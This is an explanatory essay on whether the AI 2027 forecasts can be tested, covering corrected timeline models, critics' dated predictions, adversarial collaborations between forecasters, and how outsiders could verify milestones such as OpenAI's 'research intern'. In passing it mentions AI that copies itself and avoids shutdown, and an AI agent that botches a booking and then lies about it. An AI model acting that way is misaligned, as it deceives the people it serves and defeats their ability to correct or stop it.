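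The most important mistake was in estimating how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The forecasters thought AI made research 1.1 times as fast in early 2025, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. The code used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, about 3.1, for the halfway point. When titotal ran the same formula backwards, it gave figures below 1 for earlier years, which would mean AI had slowed research down. Lifland had meant to apply the formula to the gain above 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5. That gives 1.9 at the halfway point, and this correction alone moved the median forecast nine months later.

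All the corrections, together with some small improvements by the forecasters, moved the simpler model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project described this as normal for a young field and said that 30% was still a serious possibility.

It also addressed the starting point. If doublings get quicker as AI improves, a much weaker AI should start with much slower doublings. An AI with a horizon of 15 billionths of a second is about 36 doublings behind one with a horizon of 15 minutes. Under the 10% rule, its next doubling would take about 16 years, and its horizon would become infinite after more than 160 years. This answers the thought experiment, but the forecast date still depends on the current doubling time and how much each doubling shortens the next,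 neither of which is well known. By December the forecasters preferred a doubling time of about six months and a reduction of 8%. With those numbers, and steady growth in computing power, the horizon would become infinite in about six years instead of less than four.

The forecasters kept the accelerating curve and now think they should have given it more than 45% of the weight. Their main reason is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so if one is ever built, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also argue that long tasks depend more on planning and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over well from one long task to another, so doubling a horizon of 1,000 years should be easier than doubling a horizon of one minute.

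The argument from infinity seems right, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. Horizons could grow at a steady rate for years before taking off. Lifland guesses from his own coding experience that the effect becomes substantial once horizons reach weeks or months. Kokotajlo found that assuming a steady trend, with his other estimates unchanged, delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034, although using the faster growth seen since 2024 brought it back to 2030. He also feared that METR would have stopped measuring time horizons by 2027 because long tasks are so expensive to build and test. People might then be unable to tell, when it mattered most, whether the trend was steady or heading to infinity.

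The AI Futures Project replaced the whole model that December. With Lifland's middle estimates, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from giving AI a smaller effect on research before coding is fully automated, partly because the old model had ignored that improvements to AI software get harder to find. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and the limited supply of chips for experiments added about another. Revised estimates for other inputs added the last year. Only 0.6 years of the total came from time horizons growing more slowly than the forecasters had predicted.

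The forecasters changed the date mainly because they changed their minds about how to build the model, as they said themselves. This supports titotal's view that the original date had little empirical basis. But it also shows the forecast was open to criticism, since outsiders found errors in the published code and the forecasters moved their dates.

titotal thinks people should not base life decisions on such a model. The forecasters answer that the alternative is intuition alone, and Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. The degree only pays off over a long career, so anyone who enrolls without considering AI is in effect betting that it will not transform the job soon. A reply on LessWrong, *the practical value of flawed models*, praised titotal's technical work but called its philosophical conclusions much too confident.

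### Honest revision and rescue

The programmer Taylor Lunt argued in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) that admitting to "wide error margins" did not excuse a forecast centered on about 2027. Lunt compared this to a man who says he is highly uncertain when he will die but gives an estimate exact to the second. The forecasters also gave four possibilities for the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, with chances of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%. Lunt suspected that these numbers were arbitrary, and were close to 25% only because there were four options.

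A wide distribution also makes a forecast hard to refute. Someone who gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 gives a 70% chance that it won't. If it doesn't arrive, critics would call the forecast a failure, but the forecaster can say that this was always the more likely result and choose a later median. That could be an honest revision or an attempt to save the forecast, depending on what the forecaster said beforehand.

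The AI 2027 authors have a fairly good record of disclosing their uncertainty. They acknowledged their later medians in the launch post on Astral Codex Ten and in the scenario's first footnote. A comment on the LessWrong post *analyzing a critique of the ai 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes the footnote as saying that the authors' median was "somewhat longer" and that the story showed "something like our mode". Marcus also observed that only one of the three forecasts in the appendix gave superhuman coding even a 50% chance by 2027. The authors could have made this uncertainty easier to see, but they disclosed it before the dates began to look wrong.

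Kokotajlo also said in advance what would change his forecast. At the end of December 2025 he wrote that he would expect AI sooner if the industry's revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it only doubled or did worse. He would also move his dates earlier if benchmark trends continued or sped up, though he thought they would more likely than not slow down within a year or two. However, he did not say how much he would move his dates in any of these cases. In August 2026 he moved his date by one month because of the graded pace. Before METR's November report he gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and after it he thought 2027 was likely. Both changes might be reasonable, but nobody could have worked out their size from what he had written.

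Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complained that many of the November revisions looked like people "fixing their failure to update previously". He thought the companies' own statements should have led them to revise their forecasts months earlier. If he is right, the date of a revision depends on when the forecaster started paying attention as well as when the evidence arrived.

The authors could rescue the forecast from failure by counting a weaker milestone as the one they originally predicted. This could happen by accident, because the superhuman AI researcher of November 2026 has to meet a lower standard than the one in the scenario. They could also blame a miss on a deliberate slowdown that had made little difference. It was fair to state the condition about slowdowns in advance, but they would still need to show that a slowdown explained the delay.

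A wide forecast can also fail before its main date. Even at its most aggressive, the project's August model gave the speed-up at Anthropic less than a 4% chance. If METR is right, that model has already failed a test by predicting too little progress. The new forecast is also easier to contradict than the old one, because Lifland and colleagues now call a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 likely, provided nobody deliberately slows down.

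### The critics' own dates

titotal declined to offer another model, on the grounds that it would also be shaky. titotal did write a scenario called "Slopworld" for the AI Futures Project's contest, but said that it was not a forecast. The criticism of the model can still be right, but no date will confirm it.

Marcus has made more specific predictions. He expected AI research agents to spend years as demonstrations that still needed debugging. In November 2025, he wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. His AGI prediction is still open, and he has a more precise bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. His prediction about agents already looks wrong if METR is right about how much AI is helping Anthropic.

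Lunt publicly made more than twenty predictions for the end of 2027, reasoning that gloating "doesn't count if I don't register my prediction publicly". Most of them rest on a theory that large language models will plateau. Lunt thinks they are good at "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, but bad at the "deep" thinking in which the unconscious mind makes new connections. A language model produces text one piece at a time. In Lunt's account, it loses most of its working memory after each piece, like a person who must write down one word every ten seconds and then forget everything else. If this theory is right, companies need a different kind of AI to reach superintelligence. Lunt admitted that the theory came from experience with coding and that the predictions were guesses.

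None of the predictions can fully succeed before the end of 2027, but some are already in trouble.

| Lunt's prediction for the end of 2027 | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI has not fully automated AI research | Stands so far |
| People still use "superintelligence" for something in the future | Stands among forecasters, including those who expect it soon |
| AI does not substantially speed up software projects | Doubtful at AI companies, where Kokotajlo estimates that engineers code twice as fast |
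| AI is "still not meaningfully self-improving" | Probably wrong if METR is right about Anthropic |
| People broadly agree that language models are reaching a plateau | Doing badly, since several prominent forecasters have moved their dates earlier |

Of the predictions that look doubtful, the one about self-improvement is the most interesting because it concerns AI 2027's central mechanism. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". A skeptic of the intelligence explosion replied that the report "is missing too much" for anyone to judge. Google's leaders have made similar claims. The Random Archivist, a personal newsletter, reports in a piece titled *2027* that Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto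 that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Executives have reasons to say such things, so Brin's remark adds little to METR's estimate.

Even if METR is right, Lunt could say that people are still improving the AI, only with better tools, and that this is not "meaningful" self-improvement. Other predictions are just as flexible. For example, Lunt predicts that AI will not write clever prose or make important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident", which would let Lunt dismiss almost any example. Lunt also gave no probabilities, so it is unclear how many misses would count as a failure. If Lunt were 95% sure of each of 22 independent predictions, the chance of all of them coming true would still be only about one in three.

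A few predictions are much easier to check. AI 2027 predicts that by July 2027 people will be making games of 2025 quality in a single month, and Lunt says this will not happen. Lunt also says AI will not fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, while Lifland and his colleagues now think it probably will.

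## The case that the dispute would outlast a missed date

Lunt and Lifland disagree about what AI will be able to do at the end of 2027, so by 2028 one of them should look closer to right. But many people who doubt AI 2027 also disagree with it on questions that no date in the next few years would settle, such as how fast a new technology spreads, how much a very intelligent machine could achieve from inside a data center, and what would happen once AI had taken over AI research. On this view, both sides could see 2027 go by without an automated researcher and keep their main beliefs.

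The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known statement of the skeptical position, the essay "AI as Normal Technology", in April 2025, the same month as AI 2027. They expect AI to bring gradual economic growth, as electricity and the internet did, rather than a sudden break in history.

### Invention and use

In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides a technology's progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies then build products on it, such as code editors. Some people adopt the products early, for example to make simple apps for themselves, and wider adaptation comes later. He sees a big gap between models and products, and argues that tests of a model don't show whether the products are useful.

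AI 2027's milestones are mostly about what a model can do. A company could have a superhuman coder on schedule while hospitals and banks went on much as before, and this would not surprise Narayanan and Kapoor. If the coder came three years late, we would still learn little about how fast hospitals adopt new tools.

Their disagreement with AI 2027 goes beyond adoption. They also doubt that a company can build the most capable AI inside its own laboratory. They think such an AI would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could improve even if it were very good at research.

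### What both sides expected in late 2025

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, hosted a workshop attended by Kapoor, AI 2027 co-author Thomas Larsen and the researcher Nicholas Carlini. Over two days the participants looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement and revised it with Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen until they were satisfied. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

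The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and so can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Until strong AGI exists, both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology. They expect, for example, that if AI automates one part of AI research, another part will limit progress, so research will speed up, "but not dramatically so".

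They also agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI might outscore the best human experts on every benchmark that leading companies were then reporting. But none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Reliably here means as dependably as a human travel agent, who might choose a flight at an inconvenient hour but would not send the customer to London, or fail to complete the booking and then lie about it. All five thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who wrote AI 2027, agreed "only barely", since their medians were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively.

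They differed mostly about what these events would mean and what would come after them.

| Question | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some, such as those on AI research tasks, are important evidence, although AI is less useful in practice than its scores suggest | Little about how easily AI could do the job |
| When will AI stop failing at simple errands? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |
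| What happens if AI automates AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | Other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, hold progress back |
| What will people still do better? | Very little, once strong AGI exists | Many jobs, for at least 50 years |

An AI that tops every benchmark in 2028 but still botches a flight booking would therefore fit both views. Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* two months before the joint statement. It has a section on why it is hard to find a "middle ground" between their view and AI 2027, and another on how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to another.

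The claim that the two sides do not disagree about the near term is much weaker now than it was in 2025. That year, Lifland agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, which is close to strong AGI, will arrive before 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown.

### Why a miss tells us less than an arrival

If strong AGI arrived soon, it would settle much of the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view of AI as a normal technology will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. They don't expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence, but they concede that "it is more likely that we're wrong" if AI starts to improve itself recursively.

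Narayanan and Kapoor would not have to revise their view after a missed date, because they never expected strong AGI by 2027. AI 2027 would need later dates, but its claim that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research could still be true. People can test that claim only if the automation happens, and it would not have happened yet.

Partial success would be the hardest to interpret. A reader of the joint statement asked the AI 2027 authors what they would conclude if AI did 60–70% of AI research tasks by 2027, including debugging and running experiments, but people still had to come up with new ideas. Both sides could cite that outcome as support for their view. METR's findings at Anthropic already raise the same problem, because the statement predicted faster research without defining how fast would count as dramatic. If Anthropic is improving its AI twice as fast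 as a year ago, Narayanan and Kapoor could call that an ordinary gain from better tools, and Kokotajlo could call it the start of an intelligence explosion.

However, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum reports in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* that Narayanan said in an interview he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. This report is second-hand, and "fairly general-purpose" leaves a lot of room for argument, but people could apply the test by the end of 2026.

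The five authors also said that they were working together on measures that would show in advance which of their two futures was coming. They already agree that independent auditors should check leading AI systems, that whistleblowers should have stronger protection, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. People can pursue these policies before the dispute about timelines ends.

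### A two-month search for deciding questions

The Forecasting Research Institute had already spent much longer looking for near-term questions that would bring opponents' views closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why, that ran in April and May 2023. The project studied the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, not AI timelines. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for a million years.

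The project had 22 participants. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

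The skeptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. They summarized each other's views and looked for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates of the risk. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer forecasts on four.

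Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate an ideal crux with two imaginary people. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so by 2030 they will nearly agree about the risk of extinction.

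The real participants found nothing like this. Their best question was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by roughly 5%, to about 21.5. The table gives median forecasts for this question and four others. "AI coding" and "AI writes AI" are the project's own labels.

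| Question for 2030 | Chance of "yes" (concerned / skeptics) | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes / if no | Skeptics' risk estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds dangerous abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| AI coding | 65% / 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| AI writes AI | 10% / 2% | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| US growth averages over 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
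| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |

The coding rows are the most relevant to AI 2027. Both groups thought the coding question would probably resolve "yes", and the median skeptic's estimate of the risk was the same whether it resolved "yes" or "no". If AI came to write AI, the median skeptic would double that estimate, but it would still be less than a hundredth of the concerned group's.

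The 5% figure is an average over both possible answers, and the skeptics thought "no" was far more likely. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the median skeptic would raise the estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. A surprising result could therefore change people's minds much more than the average suggests.

Arithmetic partly explains the low figure. A consistent forecaster's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't also think she has more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher, because a tenth of 1% is 0.1%. The researchers also suggest that the years before 2030 may contain too little information about 2100, that the participants may have missed better questions, and that participants may have interpreted the same question differently. When asked about an AI that resists being shut down,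 a worried person may imagine an AI defying a government, while a skeptic imagines an incident that only technically counts.

Discussion did little to close the gap. The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4, not because of the skeptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the estimates moved so little, since each side could summarize the other's best arguments well.

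This is only moderate evidence that a dispute about timelines would survive a missed date. The group was small, the researchers selected participants for their strong disagreement, and the participants were predicting their own future reactions. More basically, an event in 2030 is indirect evidence about a catastrophe in 2100, whereas the lack of an automated researcher at the end of 2027 would directly contradict a confident prediction that one would exist by then, so the 5% figure doesn't carry over to timelines.

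The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that skeptics and people concerned about AI risk disagree less about how capable AI will become than about what happens afterward. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with the AI 2027 authors is also about what happens after AI becomes very capable.

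Each group also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. The skeptics would take particular notice of other superforecasters, while the concerned participants would look to respected alignment researchers. The institute thought the most likely reason was that people expect trusted peers to change their minds only in response to important news. If so, a few widely trusted people could have a large effect on opinion after a missed date. Rosenberg and his co-authors have since published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

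### How cautious forecasters handled their own misses

So far, forecasters with long timelines have had more near-term misses to explain than critics of AI 2027 sometimes admit. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the forecasts with what happened. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI progress that occurred.

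| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Superforecasters expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but it came in 2025.

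Neither group was clearly better across all the subjects in the tournament. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for example, and expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. So the superforecasters' misses on AI don't show that they forecast badly in general, but the misses do suggest that habits that work well elsewhere made them too cautious about AI.

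The institute then checked whether people with accurate short-range forecasts held different views about long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. This supports the idea that near-term results won't show whom to trust about the long run. But the check covered risks by 2100, not timelines, and many of the 38 questions were not about AI. A person's record of forecasting AI benchmarks could still be evidence of how far to trust their AGI date. The 2030 questions will be a better test. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists by then. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

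At the end of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts and superforecasters about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, and the institute concluded that its experts were substantially underestimating AI.

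A reader objected that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total AI had solved. The objection raises a fair point about how much a single score can prove, but this kind of argument can make any miss look small, and the forecasters knew how the test worked when they made their predictions.

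Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the best evidence of how the panel's views changed. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, as a "technology of the decade", electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one level.

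The cautious side moved in the direction the evidence suggested, though not far. We can't tell whether it moved far enough, because the panelists had not said in advance how much a surprising benchmark score should change their view of 2040. Some of them may reasonably think, like Narayanan, that benchmark scores are weak evidence of AI's effect on society. We also can't tell how their AGI dates moved, because there were no earlier figures to compare with the medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

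The experts had underestimated AI at least twice and had raised their forecasts, but their near-term forecasts still look too low. In the same survey, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

A single median also doesn't show how much the panelists disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. A missed date could surprise some experts and confirm what others already believed, so they may not all respond in the same way.

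### Experts who lost their own bets

Philip Tetlock, the institute's chief scientist, had studied this problem in politics long before the AI surveys. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked experts how likely an outcome was if their own understanding of a situation was right, and how likely it was if a rival's was right. From these answers he could calculate, with Bayes' rule, how much confidence each expert should lose in their own view if the rival's prediction came true.

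Tetlock found that experts who won these bets tended to become more confident, as they should. The losers changed their minds much less than their own earlier answers required, and some did not change them at all. Experts who drew on many ideas, whom he called "foxes", came closer to following Bayes' rule than "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea.

Forecasters who were wrong defended themselves in several ways. Some said they were off only on timing and that what they predicted would still happen. Others said they had almost been right. For example, people who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power pointed out that the coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Still others said that an outside shock had upset an otherwise sound forecast.

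Any of these excuses can be true. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer beat the champion in 1997, forty years after the prediction, so Simon was wrong only about the timing. But his 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do still hasn't come true.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research led to much of modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Narayanan could also cite this example, because AI became good at reading many kinds of scans without replacing the people whose job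 includes reading them.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected many predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They found that predictors often placed it around two decades from when they were writing, and that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. This history is a good reason to distrust a confident date, but it can't show that the latest date is wrong, since anyone who eventually gets the date right will also come after many people who got it wrong.

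"Off on timing" is a weak defense for someone whose main claim was about timing. If Kokotajlo's forecast for 2027 fails, he could say that automated research is still coming and be right, but that could defend only his wider view of where AI is heading, not the forecast. A deliberate slowdown would be an outside shock, but his group's forecast already excludes one. A later section covers whether Kokotajlo and his AI 2027 coauthors have used such defenses when revising their dates.

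### When evidence has brought people together

Tetlock's results leave room for experts to learn from their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports the experiences of scholars who had worked with their rivals. About 34% said that either side's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Few had abandoned their original theory, but some had learned when their own intuition held and when their rival's did. These are self-reports, and scholars who agree to work with a rival may be more open-minded than most.

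The institute's panel also provides an example from AI. In 2022, superforecasters were much more doubtful than experts about AI progress. Among the panelists who answered the 2040 question twice, the gap between the two groups' averages fell from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level in nine months, because the superforecasters moved up faster. By 2026 they gave each of the top three levels almost the same probability as the experts did, and their median AGI date was slightly earlier. Nobody has shown that AI progress caused this, but it is what we would expect if the group with the larger errors was learning from them. The two groups moved closer without anyone reaching a milestone such as the superhuman coder.

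Hinton's forecast about radiologists was too early, but he still came to expect AI smarter than people sooner than he once had. In 2023 he said he had thought it was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer believed that. He changed his mind because he had watched AI systems improve.

Most experts in a field can change their minds too. For decades, most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's idea of drifting continents. In the 1960s, surveys found matching stripes of magnetized rock on either side of mid-ocean ridges, and within about ten years most geologists accepted that continents move. The evidence was persuasive because the theory that the seafloor spreads outward from the ridges predicted this pattern in detail, and rival theories had no good explanation for it.

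The closest thing to a test between Kokotajlo and Narayanan would be several months of measurements from a company whose AI had taken over its research. Kokotajlo expects progress there to accelerate dramatically, while Narayanan expects limits outside the company to slow it. If no such company exists by the end of 2027, this test will have to wait.

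## Whether an outsider could tell that a milestone had been reached

If a company's AI takes over its research by the end of 2027, people outside the company may not know. The AI 2027 milestones depend on what a company would choose in a situation it never faces, or on what its AI could do in an experiment nobody will run. The company could also use the AI internally for months before giving anyone else access.

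### What would settle each milestone

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines its test for the automated coder as a choice between human engineers and AI, but no company has to make that choice because it can keep both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's engineers would produce 100 units of software a month without AI, the AI would produce 110 without engineers, and together they produce 200. The milestone has been reached because the AI alone would produce more than the engineers alone. But firing the engineers would reduce output by 90 units a month, so the company keeps them and may hire more.

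An outsider could ask the company's managers whether they would rather give up the AI or the engineers. Their answer would be partly a guess, because they rarely see their engineers work without AI and have never seen the AI work without engineers. Taking the AI away for a week would be a better test, but the engineers would probably switch to an older model. Something similar happened to training experiments at OpenAI in August 2026, after the company restricted work on its new GPT-6 Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power going to Astra-class experiments fell by 59% in a week, and that extra experiments on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

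The older milestone, the superhuman coder, was easier to test. Staff at the leading company could time the AI and their best engineer on the same tasks, see whether the AI was thirty times faster, and work out how many copies the company could afford to run. Only staff could do this, because *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* predicted when the company would "internally develop" such a system. Even staff would find the automated coder hard to measure, although its definition is simpler.

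The superhuman AI researcher milestone is measured against a team of the world's best human researchers working without any AI. No company has such a team, so an outsider could instead look at whether people still choose the research directions. At OpenAI they did in August 2026, and high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of the text that its AI agents produced. However, a one-page plan can determine what ten thousand lines of code are for, so the amount of text is weak evidence of who is in charge.

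The test for top-expert-dominating AI is a thought experiment in which it automates 95% of remote jobs, and nobody will ever run that experiment. The nearest public evidence would be employment in those jobs, but that also depends on how quickly employers adopt AI.

All of these stand-ins can mislead in both directions.

| What an outsider could watch | How it could suggest the milestone too early | How it could miss the milestone |
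|---|---|---|
| Hiring and headcount of engineers | The company cuts staff to save money or buy chips | Engineers are still useful alongside AI |
| Share of code that AI writes | People still decide what to build, and check and fix the result | The share is near 100% long before the milestone, so nothing changes when it arrives |
| Share of tasks that AI finishes without help | Staff only hand over tasks they expect it to manage | Staff hand over harder tasks as AI improves, so the share stays flat |
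| Who sets research priorities | Managers defer to an AI whose judgment is worse than theirs | The company keeps people in charge for safety or legal reasons |
| Employment in remote jobs | A recession or a move of jobs abroad | Employers take years to reorganize, and people move into new work |

The share of code written by AI has already caused confusion. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded this as false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure.

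Several indirect measures changing together would be more convincing than one alone. If a company stopped hiring engineers but released much more software, and its remaining staff rarely had to correct the AI, cost-cutting would be a poor explanation for the hiring freeze.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

The companies hold most of this evidence. METR's report on Anthropic is a rare look inside one, but Anthropic redacted important parts. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, the creator of *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* ruled out suggested questions that are "impossible to resolve accurately", such as one about a secret OpenAI system. So the public will usually first hear of a milestone from the company that claims it.

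eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had the intern-level assistant, "according to our measurements".

OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction and can handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a required success rate or a limit on how much direction people may give. A system that completed one in ten of these tasks, with a researcher correcting it every hour, could arguably qualify.

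OpenAI's agents were probably much better than that, but they still needed a lot of help. The company used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and to judge whether the agents had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so they probably needed even more help with tasks of several days. The analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents failed those more often than the rest, the true success rates were lower.

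By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were putting in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of its research staff. As eWeek points out, this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A researcher who runs four agents for six hours adds three agent-workdays to the total, even if she discards all the results. Each researcher was also running more experiments than ever, but the company had much more computing power than in 2025, which could explain part of the increase.

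Some of the less impressive evidence is harder to explain away. Researchers at OpenAI were asking for technical help less often in one of its main support channels, and the company knew of no other staffed channel that the questions had moved to. One team had stopped holding help sessions. Agents seem to have taken over some troubleshooting from colleagues, although that is a long way from running a research program.

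OpenAI was open about most of these limits. It expected the overall pace of research to rise less than its figures for agents, and said people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post at the same time warning of growing dangers and calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, so the announcement wasn't simply promotional.

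Still, OpenAI chose the target, defined it and measured the result, and it announced success in the month of its deadline. To check the claim properly, an outsider would have needed a list of tasks, a required success rate and a limit on human help, all fixed in October 2025. The same problem will come up in March 2028, the deadline for OpenAI's next target, which it describes as a researcher that "can work under human supervision". OpenAI could announce success even if this system still depended on people in ways that the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher would not.

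### "AGI is not a milestone"

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually like earlier technologies, think openness would not settle whether AGI had been reached. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, they argued that AGI will arrive without a clear sign or an immediate effect. They contrasted it with the atomic bomb: an explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb immediately affected the war. They therefore think a company's announcement that it has built AGI should not change what businesses or governments do.

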